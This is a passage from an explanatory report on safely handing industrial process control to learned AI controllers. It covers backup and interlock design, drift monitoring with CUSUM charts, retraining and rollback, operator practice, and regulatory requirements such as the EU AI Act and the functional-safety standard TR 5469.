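The risk of a large safety margin is that the backup takes over more often. Suppose the AI aims for 9.2 metres, and the readings vary around that in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. About 33 of the day's 1,440 readings will be above the switching level of 9.4 metres. If the AI aims for 9.0 metres, a reading that high occurs about once in three weeks. Lowering the target reduces the stored liquid by 20 cubic metres but, unlike raising the switching level, doesn't weaken the protection.

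The US Air Force has a system that automatically pulls F-16s out of a dive when they are about to hit the ground. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot thought a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Its designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. This order makes sense because the system can't prevent collisions if pilots have switched it off. In 2016, the system saved a student pilot who had lost consciousness.

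Staff also bypass protections for reasons other than frequent false trips. In 2008, an explosion at a Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in West Virginia killed two workers. An interlock should have stopped operators from feeding a reactive chemical into a vessel before they had filled it with clean solvent and heated it. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Issues Report on 2008 Bayer CropScience Explosion* (2011), staff had bypassed the interlock, as they had on earlier occasions with managers' knowledge. The board describes pressure to resume production and faulty equipment that kept distracting operators.

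Pilots trusted the F-16 system more because they could turn it off. In a plant, the operator should be able to turn off the AI just as easily. Bypassing an interlock should be harder, and each bypass should have a time limit and a named person responsible for it.

### What to monitor after handover

A backup enforces only the limits engineers set. The learned controller in Darmstadt cost more than the old rules, but it did nothing that would have tripped an interlock. Engineers therefore need to watch for gradual changes in the AI's performance as well as emergencies.

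The most direct sign is a change in prediction errors. If the AI forecasts the column's level or estimates its purity, engineers can compare each figure with the later measurement. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (Zong, Jia and colleagues, 2026) explains that soft sensors can drift after a feedstock change, maintenance or a new control policy. Taking samples, analysing them and retraining the model may take hours or days, and meanwhile wrong estimates can affect control and alarms.

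Engineers can spot unfamiliar inputs sooner because they don't have to wait for a laboratory result. They compare current readings, and combinations of readings, with the training data. For example, high feed flow and low steam pressure may each be common in the data but never occur together.

Operator overrides can reveal problems that no sensor measures. If operators normally override the AI twice a month, six or more overrides in one month would happen by chance about once in five years. A fall in overrides is harder to interpret, since the AI may have improved or the operators may have stopped checking it.

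The Simplex design also records near misses. It logs every rejected command and every takeover by the backup, whether or not anyone decides to report them. Hobbs and colleagues suggest measuring how long the backup stays in control and how much it changes the commands. If the tank's backup took over once in the spring and five times in the summer, engineers would have reason to investigate even if the tank never overflowed.

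### A cumulative-sum chart

Individual errors vary too much to show a small change, so engineers add them up. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart expresses each prediction error $y_i$ in standard deviations, subtracts an allowance of 0.5 and adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero:

$$C_i = \max(0,\; C_{i-1} + y_i - 0.5)$$

The chart raises an alarm when the total exceeds 5. A second total does the same for errors in the other direction.

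Suppose six successive errors are 2.0, 1.0, 1.5, 0.5, 2.5 and 1.0 standard deviations. Subtracting 0.5 from each error before adding it gives running totals of 1.5, 2.0, 3.0, 3.0, 5.0 and 5.5, so the alarm sounds at the sixth error. No single error would have crossed the usual limit of 3.

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the average number of readings before each method raises an alarm:

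| Change in the average error | CUSUM chart | Limit of 3 on single readings |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 38 | 155 |
| 1 standard deviation | 10.4 | 44 |
| 3 standard deviations | 2.6 | 2.0 |

With one reading an hour, the CUSUM chart gives a false alarm about every 19 days and detects a change of one standard deviation in about ten hours. Twenty such charts would give about one false alarm a day. These figures assume that successive errors are independent. If one high reading tends to follow another, false alarms become more frequent.

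The chart is slow to detect changes smaller than its allowance. A change of a quarter of a standard deviation takes about 139 readings to detect, or almost six days. The chart also misses errors that cancel out. For example, if errors alternate between +2 and −2, neither total gets above 1.5. If engineers recalculate the normal error every week from recent data, a slow drift may become part of the baseline and never trigger an alarm.

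The most dangerous drift may be in a sensor that the AI and the chart share. If the level gauge gradually drifts low, the AI will predict a low reading and the chart will show that the prediction matches. Only a second instrument or a comparison of the tank's inflow and outflow would reveal the error. Later versions of Buncefield's gauge system could raise an alarm when the reading did not change while fuel was flowing in.

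A chart of the level also wouldn't show that a heat exchanger is fouling, because the AI compensates with more steam. So engineers should chart the valve position needed for a given feed flow as well.

### Recent tests of drift detection

Research from 2025 and 2026 supports using several kinds of monitoring together. *What Changed?* (2026) tested detectors on artificial data in which the relationship between inputs and outputs changed. A detector that used only the inputs missed all of these changes. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) notes that detectors based on prediction errors often react late, especially to gradual drift, because errors may grow only after the process has changed.

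A drift detector's false alarm rate depends heavily on how much data it receives. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran five detectors every day for 30 days on census data that had not changed. The population stability index, a widely used comparison of histograms, raised a false alarm on all 30 days when it received 50 records a day, but on an average of 1.6 days when it received 200. Another detector gave almost no false alarms but also missed nearly all the real changes. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions, had the best balance between false alarms and missed changes. Census data is very different from plant data, but small samples could also be a problem in a plant, since a column with one laboratory result an hour would take more than eight days to produce 200.

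Some faults are hard to detect even with plenty of data. *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (2026) reports a detector that averaged 0.77 across 20 faults in the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers use as a standard test. On this scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The detector scored above 0.9 on a drift fault. Researchers widely regard three of the 20 faults as undetectable, so most studies leave them out.

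A drift alarm doesn't always mean that something is wrong with the plant. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) describes a 3D-printing process in which the detector raised an alarm although the researchers had introduced no new disturbance. The nozzle had risen as the part grew, taking the process into conditions where the model was less accurate, and updating the model improved its predictions. *End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment* (2025) argues that fixed alarm thresholds don't suit industrial data for similar reasons, and uses adaptive ones. But an adaptive threshold can also adjust to a slow fault and fail to flag it, so the plant still needs some fixed limits.

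Retraining is the usual response to drift. For industrial soft sensors, *Slack More, Predict Better* (2026) suggests daily or weekly retraining when drift is slow, or retraining once a monitoring measure stays above its threshold for several consecutive periods. *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (2026) found that frequent retraining helped a lot after sudden changes and less during gradual ones.

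But retraining can make a model worse. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) warns that this is most likely when the apparent drift comes from corrupted data. If a purity sensor is failing, for example, a model retrained on its readings will learn the sensor's errors. The paper proposes retraining only when several conditions hold, alerting a person when they don't, and returning to the previous version if the new one performs worse. Engineers should check the instruments before they retrain, and keep the old model ready.

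### Taking authority away and giving it back

Staff under pressure to keep producing can always find a reason to give the AI another day. A plant owner should therefore write down the conditions for reducing its authority before launch. For the tank, they might look like this:

| Evidence | Response | Condition for return |
|---|---|---|
| Readings outside the tested range | Conventional control takes over at once | Readings stay normal for an hour and the operator agrees |
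| The backup closes the valve | The AI stays off | Engineers find the cause |
| A CUSUM alarm | Narrower valve limits | Instruments pass a check and errors return to normal |
| A laboratory result confirms the drift | Advisory mode | The AI passes its original tests again |
| A new model, pump, valve or feed | Advisory mode, then narrow limits | New tests and a clean period within the limits |

The response to a CUSUM alarm is mild because even a healthy AI would trigger about 19 a year. If each one put the AI back in advisory mode, operators would soon ignore the chart or ask engineers to make it less sensitive.

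*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a written contract for the initial decision to give an AI control. The contract states the conditions the AI must handle, the highest acceptable probability of failure, the required statistical confidence and the fallback controller. Software then approves the AI, rejects it or abstains, in which case the conventional controller keeps control. In simulations of papermaking and the Tennessee Eastman process, 4.4% of the controllers the software approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative method. The software approved or rejected the AI in 88.6% of cases.

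About one approved controller in 23 would still be unsafe, so the plant would need its interlocks. The method also assumes that the new controller is typical of the ones engineers used for calibration (500 in the simulations). If engineers train many controllers and submit only the one with the best results, the statistical guarantee no longer holds.

The backup needs a separate rule for returning control to the AI. If it returned control as soon as the tank's level fell to 9.39 metres, the AI might open the valve again and trip the backup a minute later. Repeated switching wears out the valve. A latched backup instead keeps control until it meets a separate condition, such as a level below 8.5 metres and confirmation from the operator.

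In the traditional Simplex design, the backup keeps control permanently after taking over. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, note that relatively little research had addressed returning control to the AI. Their design retrains the neural network after it proposes an unsafe action, then returns control to it. That may suit the small rover they tested it on, but in a chemical plant, a controller retrained this way should go through the same checks as any other update.

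Plant changes require new tests even when the AI stays the same. After replacing the inlet pump, engineers should measure the maximum inflow, recalculate the switching level and time the valve again. For the first days after a restart, they can make the CUSUM chart more sensitive by starting its total at 2.5 instead of zero. The chart then detects a change of one standard deviation after an average of 6.35 readings instead of 10.4. False alarms become only slightly more frequent, occurring every 430 readings on average instead of every 465.

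### Practising manual control

If the conventional controller fails too, the operators have to run the process by hand, and their skills may have faded by then. The evidence that practice preserves those skills is only indirect. In the life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues, people who left the repairs to the automation got worse at manual control. The Polish colonoscopy study suggests that practice with an AI's help may not be enough, so operators should practise with the AI switched off. Neither study tested how often a control-room crew needs to practise.

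A plant can collect that evidence itself. Suppose each of four crews runs the butadiene column by hand for one eight-hour shift a month. With a valve move every 15 minutes, each drill includes 32 moves. That is about 7% of the 480 or so that an operator working 15 shifts a month made or supervised before the AI arrived. The four drills take 32 of the roughly 720 hours in a month, so the plant loses about 4% of the AI's steam savings. During the drills, engineers can record how far the level overshoots after a feed change and how long it takes to settle. If a crew's results get worse from one drill to the next, it needs to practise more often.

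Crews should do these drills in calm conditions, so they won't practise the most difficult cases on the real column. A simulator can add a storm, a failed sensor or a sudden handover in the middle of another task.

Drills also test the equipment. Buncefield's control-room screen showed a red emergency stop button that was supposed to close the valves on the tanks. Nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors didn't know. They would have found out if they had pressed it in a drill.

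## What do regulators and standards require before handover?

There is plenty of official advice on giving an AI control of plant equipment, but few binding rules address it specifically. General safety law still applies. The EU's Seveso rules, for example, require companies that run high-hazard sites to take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents, whether a person, a PID controller or an AI operates a valve. Laws specific to AI are newer, and most of the European duties that could affect a plant start in 2027 or 2028.

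### Advice from nine agencies

CISA, its Australian counterpart and seven other government agencies published their joint guidance on 3 December 2025. It creates no legal duties.

The agencies advise plant owners to limit how far AI controls equipment without a human in the loop. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them, but they don't rule out such closed-loop control. They are firmer about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The South Korean trial in which agents changed setpoints on a live plant could still fit this advice, because a fixed safety layer determined which commands were safe.

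Before any handover, the agencies want plant owners to ask whether an established technology would do the job. If AI is the better choice, engineers should test it first on dedicated test equipment, then on more realistic systems with hardware in the loop, and only then in production. They should know how often to expect false positives and false negatives, and how the number of false positives compares with the number of real events. Without that comparison, they might not expect an AI like the compressor monitor to raise ten false alarms for every true one.

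Plant owners should also set thresholds at which control returns to a non-AI system. Logs should record the AI's actions under its own identity, so that investigators can tell whether a person, an ordinary controller or the AI moved a valve. Contracts should require vendors to disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice, and give the plant owner control over switching AI features off.

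The agencies hold humans ultimately responsible for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. But they don't state how reliable an AI has to be. In their worked example, an AI predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The targets are 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, but false alarms only have to be "rare". A plant owner has to work out an acceptable error rate from the consequences of mistakes at that plant.

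### How safety standards classify AI

Functional-safety standards are also voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires them. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, the mature standards don't cover AI, and some forbid it. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) notes that IEC 61508, the source of the safety integrity levels, does not recommend AI at level 2 or above. The Japanese ministries set the limit for machine learning at the same level.

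Under IEC 61508, engineers may use a "not recommended" technique if they justify it to the safety assessor, so the label is weaker than a ban. The entry concerns AI that corrects faults, so engineers could argue about whether it covers a learned controller.

TR 5469 is a technical report, which means that it offers information and sets no requirements. India's standards body adopted the text unchanged, as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It contains an example of a scheme that classifies an AI by how engineers use it and by how well they can verify it. The levels of use might look like this on the distillation column:

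| Level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | Decides when to shut the steam valve in an emergency |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but can't make its decisions automatically | Checks the interlock's sensor for faults |
| B1, B2 | Helps engineers develop the safety system (B1 if the resulting function can decide automatically, B2 if not) | Helps to design the interlock's logic |
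| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Changes how often the level reaches the interlock's limit |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | Estimates purity on a separate computer that can't send commands |

The report divides technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and check Class I using existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, such as extra testing, where those standards fall short. For Class III, nobody had found an adequate set of methods when the report came out in January 2024. One system can contain several classes. The software library that runs a neural network may be Class I, while the network itself is more likely to be Class II or III.

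A Class III model therefore has no recognised route to approval at levels A1 to C. At level D, engineers can use any class, because they reduce risk by applying existing methods to the equipment around the AI. Level D also allows a model to keep learning in service, whereas the other levels allow only training beforehand.

This gives a plant owner a strong reason to claim level D, but a steam-saving controller may not qualify. TR 5469's example of level C is an AI that raises or lowers the number of demands on a safety system, and a controller that sometimes drives the column to its interlock raises that number. The owner could argue for level D by adding a verified backup that takes over well before the interlock's limit, but the argument would depend on the quality of the backup.

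*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes an easier case, an AI that helps operators understand where leaking hydrogen may spread. Its designers put it at level D because an independent emergency shutdown with conventional logic performs the safety function. Operators could still trust the forecast too much, but the shutdown doesn't depend on it.

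### The unfinished successor

ISO and IEC are turning the report into a technical specification, TS 22440, which will contain requirements. BSI, the British standards body, says the project exists because gaps in existing safety standards make it difficult for industries to adopt AI. According to the German project listing, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 covers AI inside a safety function, conventional protection around an AI, and AI used to design safety functions. Engineers are to use Part 1 together with existing standards.

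ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* gives examples of application and lists 11 April 2026 as the date comments closed on its committee draft. The text can still change after that stage, so a vendor's claim to comply with the draft is much weaker evidence than a certificate under a finished standard.

### Which plants the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act is binding, but its main duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. An industrial AI can be high-risk if it is a safety component, either in critical infrastructure or in a product that needs an outside safety assessment under certain other EU laws. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists the critical infrastructure as digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. An ordinary chemical plant is not on that list, but its vessels may come under the EU's pressure-equipment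 rules, which are among the other laws that can make a system high-risk.

Much therefore depends on what counts as a safety component. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, narrowed the definition. An AI used only for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation or automation no longer qualifies. But an AI whose failure would endanger health and safety does qualify, whatever its purpose.

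The amendment doesn't specify whether to judge a failure with or without the plant's other protections. This matters a great deal for a column, because an AI that saves steam would probably fall outside the definition if it ran behind a reliable interlock, but might fall inside it without one.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the draft excludes infrastructure systems that don't directly protect anything. Cuatrecasas, another law firm, adds that involving a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class. A plant owner therefore can't avoid the duties just by keeping a safety AI in advisory mode. The draft predates the July amendment, so the final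 version may differ.

### What the Act requires of high-risk systems

The EU AI Act divides the duties between the provider, usually the vendor, and the deployer, here the plant owner. Under Article 14, the vendor must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, staying aware of automation bias, overriding its output, and stopping it in a safe state. Under Article 26, the plant owner must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

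The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy (Article 15) but sets no minimum figure. The vendor must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and how that was measured. A vendor could report 95% accuracy on familiar feeds, and the plant owner would still need to ask about accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

The system must also record events automatically, and both companies must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The logs may help investigators after an accident, but six months is a short record for judging reliability. Six months without a failure is consistent with an average of up to about six failures a year. A plant owner who wants stronger evidence should keep the logs much longer than the law requires.

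### The dates after the 2026 amendment

The European Union postponed the duties for high-risk AI because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duties had been due to apply to critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026.

| Date | Binding rule |
|---|---|
| Already in force | Companies that use AI must take measures to support their staff's understanding of it |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies |
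| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for safety components in critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for safety components of products under other EU safety laws; AI requirements for machinery must apply by now |

Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt. If a vendor has lawfully sold even one unit of a model by then, it can keep selling that model without meeting the duties until the design changes significantly. Retraining might count as a significant change, so a plant owner should ask the vendor about it before buying a controller that will need regular updates.

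### Machinery

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to a legislative update from AREA (2026), a European refrigeration industry association. It covers equipment with powered moving parts, which would include a compressor but not the shell of a distillation column.

The regulation contains some rules for machines with "self-evolving" behaviour. The control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Manufacturers must make it possible to record data about safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. An independent body must assess safety components that use self-evolving machine learning. These rules clearly suit a model that keeps learning in service, but it is less clear how they apply to one frozen before delivery.

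The July amendment took machinery out of most of the AI Act's high-risk rules to avoid overlap. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires them to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers may use the AI Act's standards to show compliance.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* argues that the change leaves a gap in AI safety rules, and attributes it to lobbying by parts of the machinery industry. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that the general health and safety requirements still apply in full in the meantime. Both can be right, because a manufacturer must still make a safe compressor in 2027 but will have less detailed rules for showing that its learned controller is safe.

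### A nuclear regulator's approach

Nuclear power has some of the strictest rules on control software. According to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, the nuclear software standard IEC 60880 bans AI where high safety integrity is required.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2023 AI strategic plan defined levels of AI use, from no AI, through AI that assists or augments human decisions, to machine decisions under human supervision and then without human intervention. The commission expected that higher levels might need closer scrutiny. The plan prepared the commission's staff to review AI proposals but set no requirements for plants, so a reactor owner could not treat a level on this scale as permission to use AI.

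In 2024, the commission published joint principles with the British and Canadian nuclear regulators, which are also advisory. They address how serious an AI's failure would be as well as how much autonomy it has, much as the Japanese guideline does for chemical plants.

### Does mandatory oversight add safety or assign blame?

CISA and its partners argue that human oversight makes plants safer because operators know things about the plant that the AI doesn't, can catch its errors, and stay in practice for an emergency by taking part in decisions. A legal duty can also strengthen an operator's position. Under the AI Act, the person overseeing a high-risk system must have the authority to do the job, so an operator shouldn't need permission to stop the AI, as some at Yokkaichi did.

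Critics reply that a person can have responsibility without real control. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. The nearest operator takes the blame for an automated system's failure and so protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish's cases include Three Mile Island.

After examining 41 policies, Ben Green makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. Requiring oversight can then do harm, because a person's presence makes a faulty algorithm seem acceptable. Green studied government decisions rather than industrial control, where operators have instruments and can often see the result of an action within minutes. But the experiments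 on human approval also give reason to doubt that adding a person always improves on a good AI.

The objection is strongest when the law or a plant owner requires a person to approve every action. For industrial control, the AI Act requires oversight suited to the system's risk, autonomy and setting, not approval of every action, so a stop button and a well-trained operator may be enough. TR 5469 also allows technical control functions to validate or approve an AI's decisions, which suits faults that develop too quickly for a person to handle.

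Green proposes requiring evidence that human oversight works before anyone relies on it. Neither the AI Act nor the nine agencies' guidance sets a minimum share of errors that the person must catch, but a plant owner can use a simulator to measure the share that operators do catch. Operators who catch nine of ten planted AI errors in time add real protection. If they catch only two, the owner needs a better display, a slower process or an automatic safeguard, and should not count the operators as the main protection against the AI's mistakes.
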